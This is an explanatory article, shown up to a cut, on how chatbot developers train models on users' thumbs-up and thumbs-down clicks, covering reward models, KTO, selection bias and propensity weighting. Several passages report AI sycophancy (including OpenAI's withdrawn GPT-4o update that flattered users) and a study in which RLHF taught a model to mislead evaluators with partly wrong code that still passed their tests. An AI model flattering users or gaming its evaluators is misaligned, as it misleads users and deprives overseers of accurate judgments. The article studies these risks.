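# Risks of training AI models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks

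## How a thumbs click becomes a training signal

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside their answers. Users click them to show whether they liked an answer, and some companies use these clicks to train later versions of the model. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments, rather than a fixed rule, define what counts as a good answer. A click is a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what the developer wants, which is roughly an answer that is accurate, useful and safe. Good answers often get a thumbs up, but training on clicks becomes risky when users like bad answers or dislike good ones, because the training process has access only to the click.

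A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Developers usually train the model first to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then on example conversations that show how an assistant should respond, and finally on people's judgments of its answers. Those judgments can come from users' clicks, but they more often come from annotators, who are paid to judge answers by written guidelines.

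### What a click records

When a user clicks, the developer records the conversation, the answer, and a single label, good or bad. Annotators usually compare answers instead. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common practice, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a five-point or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers then often reduce this rating to a record of which answer the annotator preferred.

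Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels out the effects of the prompt itself, such as a hard question or an impossible request. A click on a single answer can reflect those effects, as well as the user's mood. Someone who asks a chatbot for a refund it cannot issue may press thumbs down on the best reply available, and someone in a good mood may press thumbs up on a mediocre one. But as Lambert points out, the winning answer in a comparison may still be wrong, only less so than the other. A thumbs down can show that an answer was poor in itself.

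Annotators also have instructions on what to value, while users who click have none but know what they were trying to get done. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, as normally happens with clicks. The worry is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user in ways that compromise accuracy or sound judgment.

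Some products show a user two answers and ask which is better. Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT example in which the two answers were so similar in content that the user's choice could provide little information.

### Three uses for the same clicks

Developers can use clicks to find errors by having staff read the rated conversations and work out what went wrong. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), for instance, says that specially trained teams review users' feedback and the chats that come with it. Here the click only identifies a conversation to review, so a reviewer who finds that the user disliked a correct answer can leave the answer alone.

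Developers can also use clicks to compare versions of a model. In an A/B test, a developer randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares their behavior, such as how often each group presses thumbs up. Random assignment deals with much of the noise in single clicks, since hard questions and bad moods fall about equally on both groups. A difference in clicks between the groups therefore reflects the versions, but it may not reflect a difference in quality. Lambert compares collecting preferences from everyday users to A/B testing, and notes that some applications use the results only to evaluate models while others train on them.

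Clicks can also be used for training, where they serve as a reward and a program changes the model to earn more of it. This is the only use that alters the model directly. After an error review or an A/B test, a person still has to decide what to do, whereas in training the clicks shift the model's probabilities without anyone judging whether each click was deserved.

### Training through a reward model

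One way developers use clicks to train a chatbot is to first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how an answer would be judged. Training the chatbot requires scores for answers it has just produced, which users haven't seen or clicked on yet, so the reward model provides those scores.

For annotators' comparisons, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out the usual recipe. The reward model gives a score $r(x,y)$ to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, where the prompt includes the earlier conversation. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of

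$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so anything that the prompt adds to both of them drops out.

Clicks come one at a time, and the natural substitute is ordinary logistic regression. Writing $c=1$ for thumbs up and $c=0$ for thumbs down, the developer minimizes the average of

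$$-c\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y)\big)-(1-c)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y))\big)$$

After training, $\sigma(r(x,y))$ estimates the probability that a user who clicks on this answer will give it a thumbs up. No terms cancel this time, so the score mixes the quality of the answer with the difficulty of the question and the temperament of the people who click. Other reactions can replace the thumb. Meta, for example, has experimented with a reward model that predicts "Love" reactions.

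Reinforcement learning comes next. The chatbot answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the chatbot so that highly scored answers become more likely. This cycle repeats many times without any users taking part. The reward model stands in for the people who clicked, even when the chatbot begins to write answers unlike any they rated.

Left to itself, this process can raise the score at the expense of everything else, including grammatical text. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the version of the chatbot from which this round of training began. In the notation of Ethayarajh and colleagues, training looks for the model that maximizes

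$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the new model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability under the reference model. Researchers call such a set of probabilities a policy. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and the new model's answers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log[\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)]$ over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new model assigns more probability to answers that the reference model would rarely give. The positive number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

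This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best new policy, $\pi^*$, is proportional to the old one times an exponential of the reward, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is because, for any given prompt, the quantity to maximize equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the new model, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the maximum comes when the divergence is zero and $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$.

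An invented example shows the effect of the exponential. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its answers with a compliment, and that those answers get a thumbs up in 62% of clicks, compared with 50% for all other answers. Under the logistic score above, the compliment raises the reward by about 0.5. The best new policy then opens with a compliment about 1.6% of the time with $\beta=1$, and about 60% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. A modest advantage in clicks can therefore become the model's usual habit if the developer sets a low penalty for departing from the reference model.

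Actual training runs do not reach the exact optimum, but the formula shows which direction they push the model and what the penalty can do. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. For other answers, the penalty depends on how far the model moves from the reference model, so a shift of a given size gets the same penalty whether the answer scores well because it is better or because the reward model is flawed.

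### Training on the labeled answers themselves

The other route skips the reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains the chatbot directly on single answers marked good or bad, which is the form thumbs clicks take. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed the method partly because such labels are cheaper and more abundant than comparisons between answers.

The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to feel losses more strongly. KTO borrows the shape of that account. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

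$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big]$$

with

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)},\qquad z_0=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y'|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)\big)$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has a good label}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has a bad label}\end{cases}$$

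$D$ is the collection of labeled answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ now means the average over it. The symbols $x$, $y$, $\theta$, $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\sigma$ mean what they did before. The quantity $r_\theta(x,y)$ measures how much more likely the new model is than the reference model to give this answer. It serves as a reward, although no reward model produces it. The reference point $z_0$ is the new model's general drift from the reference model, with $y'$ standing for any answer it might give. The value $v(x,y)$ measures how well the model has responded to one label. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad labels count. The term $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies to the answer, and it serves only to keep the loss from going below zero.

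At the start of training the two models are identical, so $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both zero and every example contributes $\lambda_y/2$ to the loss. For an answer with a thumbs up, the loss falls as the new model makes that answer more likely, provided the increase is larger than the general drift $z_0$. For an answer with a thumbs down, the loss falls as the answer becomes less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that if the model raises the probability of a good answer by some blunt change, $z_0$ rises too and training makes no progress, so the model has to learn what made the answer good. Computing $z_0$ exactly would be slow, so they estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same small batch.

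In the reinforcement learning formula, $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In KTO it sets how quickly $v$ levels off, which in practice has a similar restraining effect. Because $v$ levels off, an example hardly changes the model when $r_\theta-z_0$ is far from zero in either direction. This is useful because a thumbs up on an answer that the model has come to treat as very unlikely may be a slip of the finger. But correct labels that are hard to learn from can have little effect for the same reason, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge.

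When one label is much more common than the other, the weights should be adjusted. For $n_D$ good labels with weight $\lambda_D$ and $n_U$ bad ones with weight $\lambda_U$, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D/\lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5. If bad labels outnumber good ones ten to one, each good label should count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. They tested this by discarding up to 90% of the good examples before training Llama-7B, a small open model, with KTO. The model still did better than one trained with Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that needs comparisons between pairs of answers. In another test they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, and KTO again did better.

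These results are good evidence that an algorithm can learn from one-answer labels, but weaker evidence that it can learn from clicks. Ethayarajh and colleagues took their labels from existing sets of comparisons, marking the preferred answer as good and the other as bad. Even with one answer per prompt, each label still depended on someone comparing that answer with another, which a thumbs click does not.

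The two routes also carry different risks. KTO trains the chatbot only on answers that people have labeled, whereas reinforcement learning lets it try out new answers, so it can learn to give ones that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

### Why companies want clicks

Paid judgments are expensive and slow. Lambert describes a contract worth about half a million dollars as small. The work typically arrives in weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches for poor quality. A click costs the company almost nothing. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its account of an update it withdrew in 2025 for flattering users, OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in a thousand of them had clicked once a week, OpenAI would have collected half a million labels every week.

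Clicks also come from people using the model for their own tasks, which an annotator can only imagine. These users are rating answers from the model now in use, and Lambert stresses that judgments help most when they concern answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. A purchased dataset becomes less useful with each new model, while users keep supplying new clicks on the latest one.

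In August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to adults in the United States. Its messages had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and anyone who pressed thumbs down got a follow-up question. In 2023 Meta's researchers presented BlenderBot 3x, trained on conversations and feedback from users who had agreed to take part. In their tests, people preferred it to the original, and it gave safer replies in difficult conversations. Clicks and conversations from the public can therefore improve a model, at least when researchers carefully choose which of them to train on.

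### What the companies say about ratings

OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it trains its models with signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Individual users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but if they still rate an answer, the company may train on the entire conversation, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products by default.

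Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company "will" use rated material for training even if the user has opted out, whereas OpenAI writes only that it "may". When a user clicks a thumbs button, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. Anthropic does not train on business customers' conversations by default, but a thumbs click permits it to. The owner of a team or enterprise plan can switch the rating buttons off.

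If users of Google's Gemini apps turn off a setting called Keep Activity, Google does not use their future chats to improve its AI models unless they submit feedback. When they do, Google collects the feedback along with the last 24 hours of their chats and any files in them. It may use all of this to develop its machine-learning technologies, and it keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. The Gemini notice refers to "feedback" in general, while Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its tool for developers, explicitly mentions thumbs ratings.

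Meta is the least specific. It says that it trains on people's interactions with its AI features and that labels on its data may include human ratings, but it does not mention thumbs. According to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), Meta's December 2025 privacy policy counts feedback to the AI among the interactions it collects and uses to improve its products. Many Meta users may have no opt-out for a rating to override, since Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta let only people in Brazil and Europe opt out of training.

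These policies set out what the companies may do with a rating, but not how much weight clicks carry in training or whether a company uses a reward model, KTO or something else. When people who have opted out of training at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google click a thumb, they give the company conversations that it would otherwise mostly have to leave out. What the company can learn from these users therefore depends heavily on what prompts them to click.

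## Who clicks, and on which answers

Most answers never get a click. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a chat assistant for programmers, clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 answers, or 0.6% of the total. Those clicks came from 2% of conversations. Meta's "Love" reaction is even rarer, at about 0.1%.

A low number of clicks is not a problem in itself, since a pollster can estimate the views of a whole country from a thousand people picked at random. But users decide for themselves whether to click, and this can cause selection bias, the error that arises when the answers that get clicks differ systematically from those that do not. The term is standard in research on recommender systems, which choose songs, films or products for people. Chen, Dong and colleagues explain in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) that users of these systems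 are free to choose which items to rate, so their ratings are not a representative sample.

### Liking an answer and clicking on it

For an answer to get a thumbs up, the user has to like it and then has to bother to click. Let $q$ be the probability that a user likes a given answer, $p_+$ the probability that a user who likes it presses thumbs up, and $p_-$ the probability that a user who dislikes it presses thumbs down. Leaving aside slips of the finger,

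$$P(\text{thumbs up})=q\,p_+,\qquad P(\text{thumbs down})=(1-q)\,p_-$$

The developer wants to know $q$ but can learn only the two products from the click log. Statisticians call $p_+$ and $p_-$ propensities. A propensity here is the probability that a given user leaves a click on a given answer.

The share of positive clicks can differ widely from the share of satisfying answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers and 80% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users press thumbs up 0.2% of the time, and dissatisfied users, who have more reason to react, press thumbs down 1% of the time. The log would then contain 160 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, so only 44% of the clicks would be positive even though 80% of the answers were satisfying.

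A reward model trained on clicks to predict how often an answer will get a particular reaction, such as "Love", learns the product $q\,p_+$. It gives high scores both to answers people like and to answers that prompt people to click, and it cannot separate the two.

The logistic reward model described earlier learns only from answers that got a click, so the split takes a different form. Dividing one product by the other gives the odds that a click is a thumbs up, and with enough data the model's score settles at the logarithm of those odds:

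$$r=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{p_+}{p_-}$$

The first term rises with the share of users who like the answer, while the second depends only on who clicks. If the ratio $p_+/p_-$ were the same for every answer, the second term would do no harm in training, because adding the same constant to every score does not change which answers the chatbot learns to prefer.

Training goes wrong when the ratio varies from one kind of answer to another. Suppose the chatbot ends some answers with a warm sign-off, which leaves satisfaction at 80% but doubles the rate at which satisfied users click, to 0.4%. Then 100,000 such answers get 320 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, so 62% of the clicks are positive, and the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.7, higher than without the sign-off. That difference multiplies the odds of a warm sign-off by about a thousand under the formula for the best new policy with $\beta=0.1$.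 The chatbot learns to write warm sign-offs because they get more satisfied users to click, even though users like these answers no better than the others.

### Who uses the buttons

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, report a survey of 526 ChatGPT users from May 2023, about six months after the chatbot's release. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs buttons, 29% had written a comment, and 63% had answered a question that appeared after ChatGPT regenerated an answer, asking whether the new version was better. Of the 400 who had used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT.

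These shares are much too high for ChatGPT's users in general, because Cooper and Zafiroglu were looking for people who gave feedback. They advertised on their own social media accounts and in forums for developers and AI enthusiasts. They also recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, where they first asked candidates whether they used chatbots and submitted feedback. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. The answers also rely on memory, and a person who reports rating "most times" may have clicked once in a session of twenty answers. Cooper and Zafiroglu say their findings are exploratory and do not generalize to all ChatGPT users.

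The survey is also old. In spring 2023 only about one American adult in seven had tried ChatGPT, so the respondents were early adopters. By May 2024 OpenAI had also replaced the empty text box that opened after a thumbs down with a list of possible complaints.

Daily users in the sample were more likely than others to have used the thumbs buttons, although the association was weak (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). If this pattern holds more widely, heavy users have a large influence on training, since they also see more answers they could rate.

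Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked 78 people who had given no feedback why not. The most common reason, given by 35%, was that they did not know they could. Another 27% lacked the time or interest, and 22% were satisfied and saw no need. Only one person was dissatisfied but thought feedback would change nothing. These percentages are rough because the sample is small, but they show that people withhold feedback for several reasons, including satisfaction. The survey is less informative about why people click, because only the 152 respondents who had written comments were asked about their motives. Their main motive was to contribute to AI development, and raising social or ethical concerns came last among the listed options.

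Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people for *Feedback by Design*. Eleven used chatbots for complex work such as coding and research. When an answer disappointed them, most rephrased the request, while others started a new conversation, switched to another chatbot or did the job themselves. The remaining five, among them schoolteachers and retired people, used chatbots mainly for everyday questions, and most of them had not known that they could give feedback. The sample is tiny, and the study covered every kind of feedback, including corrections typed into the chat. Still, the interviews suggest that many bad answers get no thumbs down because users try something else instead.

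If one answer makes users angry and an equally bad one makes them quietly give up, the second has a lower $p_-$, so the reward model gives it a higher score.

Some of the obstacles to giving feedback that Sharma and colleagues found apply less to thumbs than to written feedback. Several people said they could tell that an answer was wrong but struggled to explain why, and a thumbs down requires no explanation. Product design also affects how much feedback people give. Twenty people who tried both ChatGPT and a version with added feedback aids gave more and better feedback with the aids. A company that redesigns its buttons therefore changes how likely people are to click, and the share of positive clicks can move even if the model has not changed.

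Clicks can make a chatbot look worse than it is, but they do not always do so. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose quality was 34% according to the ratings and 83% after a statistical correction. The second figure is an estimate, not a count of satisfied users, but the gap fits the common expectation that people click mainly to complain. By contrast, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, reports that 75.7% of a sample of ratings from October 2024 were thumbs up, as were 73.4% of a sample from November. It also warns that people who rate are self-selected and that the conversations they rate may differ from ordinary use.

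The Claude figure does not measure how many users were satisfied. If dissatisfied users were five times as likely to click as satisfied ones, a rate of 75.7% would mean that about 94% of answers satisfied people. If satisfied users were twice as likely to click, it would mean about 61%.

### Ratings of songs that listeners did not choose

To measure selection bias directly, researchers need opinions that people would not have volunteered. In 2006, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues collected such opinions from American listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo! Music's internet radio service (*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, 2007). Listeners could rate the current song on a five-point scale, and their ratings influenced what the service played next.

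Nearly 36,000 people took part, and the main analysis covers the 5,400 who had already rated enough songs for a comparison. Marlin and colleagues asked them how often they rated a song, depending on what they thought of it. For songs they loved, 94% said "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and only 37% for songs they felt neutral about. When asked directly, 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

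The participants then rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and could first hear a thirty-second clip of each. Marlin and colleagues compared these ratings with those the same people had given earlier to songs they chose themselves from the same set. High ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. In about 1,700 cases a person had rated the same song both times, and the two ratings agreed well, so people had not simply become harsher in the meantime.

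Another cause of the gap is that LaunchCast adapted to each listener's taste, so people mostly heard songs they were likely to enjoy and could not rate the songs they never heard. Marlin and colleagues also grant that a difference between the two sets of ratings is not conclusive by itself, so they base their argument on both the ratings and what listeners said about their own habits.

The statistical name for the problem is data "missing not at random". For clicks, the data would be missing at random if, once the developer knew everything in the conversation, the user's opinion made no further difference to the chance of a click:

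$$P(\text{click}\mid\text{conversation},\text{opinion})=P(\text{click}\mid\text{conversation})$$

Data are missing not at random when this equation fails, meaning that whether an opinion gets recorded depends on the opinion itself. Despite its name, "missing at random" does not require everyone to click equally often. Programmers could click ten times as often as poets, and the condition would still hold if happy and unhappy programmers clicked at the same rate, and happy and unhappy poets did too. The developer could then correct the totals by weighting each group by its share of all conversations. But if unhappy programmers click more than happy ones, reweighting the groups does not correct for this.

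The usual tests can also miss this kind of bias. *Recommender Systems*, a follow-up paper by Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, describes an imaginary service where people only rate songs they would give five stars. A model trained on those ratings learns to predict five stars for everything. Developers normally test a model on ratings they have held back from training, but here those are all five stars too, so the model scores perfectly, even if listeners would have given one star to every song they left unrated. The example is fairly close to reality, since about 90% of YouTube ratings were once five stars. Likewise, a reward model trained on thumbs can predict held-back clicks very well and still be wrong about the answers that nobody clicked on.

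LaunchCast's exact pattern may not carry over to chatbots. Its listeners had a strong incentive to rate songs they loved or hated, because rating was their only control over what the service played. Marlin and colleagues expect some bias wherever people choose what to rate, but they expect its form to depend on what people gain from rating. Chatbot users gain little immediate benefit from rating an answer, and they can ask for a better one if they want it. That may be why clicks are so rare in chatbots, but it doesn't suggest that the people who do click are typical.

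### Correcting for who clicks

If the developer knew the propensities, it could correct the counts simply by dividing each one by its propensity. In the first example, satisfied users clicked 0.2% of the time, so the 160 thumbs up stand for 80,000 satisfied users. Dissatisfied users clicked 1% of the time, so the 200 thumbs down stand for 20,000 dissatisfied users. Together these totals give the true satisfaction rate of 80%.

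This is inverse propensity weighting, which Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought to the training of recommender systems. In general form it estimates an average over all $N$ answers from the clicked ones alone:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{clicked}}\frac{\delta_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the propensity for answer $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the quantity the developer wants to average. A developer measuring satisfaction sets $\delta_i$ to 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. A developer training a reward model sets $\delta_i$ to the model's loss on that answer. The method works because answer $i$ enters the sum with probability $p_i$ and is weighted by $1/p_i$, so on average it counts once.

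The difficulty is finding the propensities. The developer can see the opinion behind each click but cannot see how many silent users shared it. Schnabel and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which for a thumbs down gives

$$p_-=\frac{P(\text{thumbs down}\mid\text{click})\;P(\text{click})}{P(\text{dissatisfied})}$$

The log contains both terms in the numerator, which are 200/360 and 0.36% in the example. It does not contain the denominator, which is the share of dissatisfied users among all users, including those who never clicked. The formula gives the correct propensity of 1% only if the guess for that share matches the true value of 20%.

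Collecting more clicks does not solve this. The log gives two numbers, and there are three unknowns, so very different situations produce exactly the same clicks:

| Share of users satisfied | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | Log for 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 160 up, 200 down |
| 60% | 0.27% | 0.5% | 160 up, 200 down |
| 80% | 0.2% | 1% | 160 up, 200 down |
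| 95% | 0.17% | 4% | 160 up, 200 down |

Morandi and Viswanathan found the same problem in a simulation. They took a public collection of chatbot answers scored by GPT-4, treated those scores as the truth, and generated artificial clicks with varying amounts of selection bias. The raw share of positive clicks differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. They then grouped the conversations by topic and tried several statistical corrections. Corrections that assumed little about how often people click were still off by 22 to 33 points, but adding rough expectations about those rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

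They suggest that a company can take these expectations from its own feedback log, using how often users click thumbs up and how far thumbs down outnumber thumbs up. But every row of the table has the same log, so the improvement must depend on the accuracy of further assumptions about how satisfied and dissatisfied users behave.

The developer could settle the question by asking a random sample of users for their opinion. If 1,000 users were asked and all replied, the developer would know the share of satisfied users to within about 2.5 percentage points. The clicks would still be useful, because a reward model needs labels on far more answers than a survey can cover, and the developer could use the survey to work out how to weight them. Schnabel and colleagues demonstrated this weighting on the Yahoo! data. They used 5% of the randomly assigned ratings, roughly 2,700, to estimate the propensities.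 They trained one model with the weights and another without, both on ratings of songs the listeners had chosen themselves. On the remaining randomly assigned songs, the average squared error was 0.99 for the weighted model and 1.89 for the unweighted one.

They also tried predicting the propensity from what is already known about the person and the item, which needs no random sample. In a simulated coat shop with 290 participants, this cut the error by only 9%. The method also assumes that, once those known facts are taken into account, a person's opinion of an item has no effect on whether they rate it. That assumption is in doubt for thumbs clicks.

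The correction is harder for chatbots than for radio. As the warm sign-off example showed, propensities can depend on the kind of answer as well as on the user's opinion of it. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024) studied this combination in recommender systems in *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias*. They found that correcting for only one factor did poorly when both mattered, and that correcting for both takes much more data, because the developer has to estimate a propensity for each combination of item and rating. Every song in the Yahoo! study had at least 500 existing ratings, but a chatbot may give a particular answer only once, so the developer has to decide which answers are similar enough to share a propensity.

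Rare clicks also make the weights unstable. Among 1,000 answers of one kind, the example's rates would produce one or two thumbs up and about two thumbs down. Each further thumbs up would add 500 satisfied users to the estimate, so one stray click could make an ordinary kind of answer look excellent. For people who never click, perhaps because they do not know about the buttons, the propensity is zero, so no weight can recover their opinions. When people click to manipulate the model, their clicks need not reflect their opinions at all.

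Some people will ignore even a random survey, and whether they answer may also depend on their opinion. Still, a direct question should draw replies from many people who would never have looked for a feedback button.

Researchers are now trying to build the split into the reward model itself. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) presents ImplicitRM, which trains one small network to estimate whether users prefer an answer and another to estimate whether they will act on that preference. This lets the estimated chance that users act vary from answer to answer. The ambiguity in the table remains, so the method still needs assumptions about what separates liking from clicking.

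### Whether follow-up messages can fill the gap

Many users also react by writing another message, and a developer could look there for opinions missing from the clicks. "That's wrong, the meeting is on Tuesday" is a complaint even if the user doesn't press thumbs down, and it shows what the problem is.

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats. A language model classified about 82% of the messages as expressing no opinion of the previous answer, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. In a sample the researchers read, most of the neutral messages were new requests. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports a similar figure for positive feedback, 1.25% of user messages, and attributes it to satisfied users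 often just ending the conversation.

Follow-up messages therefore cover more conversations than clicks do, but they have their own selection bias. In WildChat, complaints outnumbered praise 17 to 1, while in the Claude sample thumbs up outnumbered thumbs down about 3 to 1. The conversations come from different products and periods, but answer quality is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Much of it probably arises because people write follow-up messages for different reasons than they click.

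Some complaints are also unjustified. Peng and colleagues found users objecting when a model had correctly refused a dangerous request. They used a language model to find such cases and corrected about 572 labels in a final dataset of 186,000. On a test that pairs a refusal of a sensitive request with an answer that complies, the reward model scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time with the correction and 28.5% without it. But on harmless requests, the correction reduced how often the model scored the helpful answer higher, from 97% to 72%. A small number of labels can evidently determine how a reward model scores refusals, probably because few other examples in the data involve refusals.

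Training on the filtered follow-up messages produced a good reward model. On a difficult test of whether a reward model can judge answers regardless of their style, the larger version of WildReward, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7%, while a model almost nine times its size, trained in the usual way on comparisons between answers, scored 54%. On another standard test, WildReward scored 86% and that model scored 95.1%. For a dataset of a given size, feedback from more users produced better results, which is an advantage of public feedback over a small team of annotators.

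Training on such feedback with less filtering has worked less well. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used KTO to encourage answers that drew praise and discourage answers that drew complaints. On one test of harder questions, the score of Vicuna, a small model, fell from 26.0 to 24.3 or 21.3, depending on the source of the conversations. Its score on easier questions barely changed. Mistral, another small model, improved on most of the tests. Liu and colleagues also found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were thanking the model for doing something it should have refused.

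Some of this noise came from the language model that Liu and colleagues used to find the feedback. When they checked it against fully labeled conversations, it sorted messages correctly into positive, negative and neutral only 55% of the time. They also found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about equally common whether the user went on to praise, complain or do neither, so most complaints were about answers that really had disappointed someone.

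Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied directly to that study in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took 1,000 real user complaints and asked models to revise the answers, with and without seeing the complaint. A large model fixed the problem 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% with it. For a small model the rates were 26% and 53%. Another language model judged whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed only modestly with human checkers on the real conversations, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the gains also appeared in an experiment where the researchers planted the errors themselves and knew the right correction.

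They argue that earlier studies undervalued feedback because of how they compared the results. In some of the real conversations, the large model fixed the problem only when it was given the complaint. A judge model that compared the two versions picked the fixed one in just 34% of these cases. This supports the view that users notice faults that a language model misses. It does not show that training on complaints improves a model's later answers, because the models were given each complaint and revised one answer at a time.

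Even a valid complaint may not reflect what other people want. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which left 47.9%. They excluded, for example, feedback from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. Because that user gave a reason, a developer can leave the message out of general training. If the user had pressed thumbs down instead, the developer would have known only that someone disliked the recipe.

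## When users prefer a pleasing answer to an accurate one

If every user rated every answer, there would be no selection bias, and the clicks would show exactly how many people liked each answer. They still wouldn't show how many answers were right. A person can sincerely like a wrong answer or dislike a correct one for any of four common reasons.

Users often cannot check the answer. Someone who asks for a summary of a long contract has usually not read it, so a fluent summary that leaves out the penalty clause looks as good as a complete one. Other users rate an answer before they can find out whether it was right, as when a shopper clicks thumbs up on a television recommendation before the television arrives.

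Many people also enjoy agreement. A man who describes a quarrel with his sister may prefer to hear that he did nothing wrong, even if he owes her an apology. Some correct answers disappoint however they are worded. A parent who asks which food caused a child's rash wants a name, and may press thumbs down on "I am not sure" even when no honest answer could be more definite. Users can also object to correct refusals, as some WildChat users did when a model rightly turned down a dangerous request.

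### Answers that only look correct

When people cannot fully check an answer, training rewards whatever convinces them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's verdicts on a model's answers with the known correct verdicts, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training made the model better at convincing the evaluators without making it more correct. On programming problems, it learned to write programs that were partly wrong but still passed every test the evaluators had designed. Its code also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. The researchers used an ordinary training procedure and had not designed the reward to encourage deception.

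Chatbot users are usually less able than paid evaluators to judge whether an answer is accurate. Developers can give evaluators more time or a reference answer, while users rarely ask questions they can already answer. Programmers are a partial exception because they normally run the code, but they may rate it before a bug appears.

### How people rate agreement

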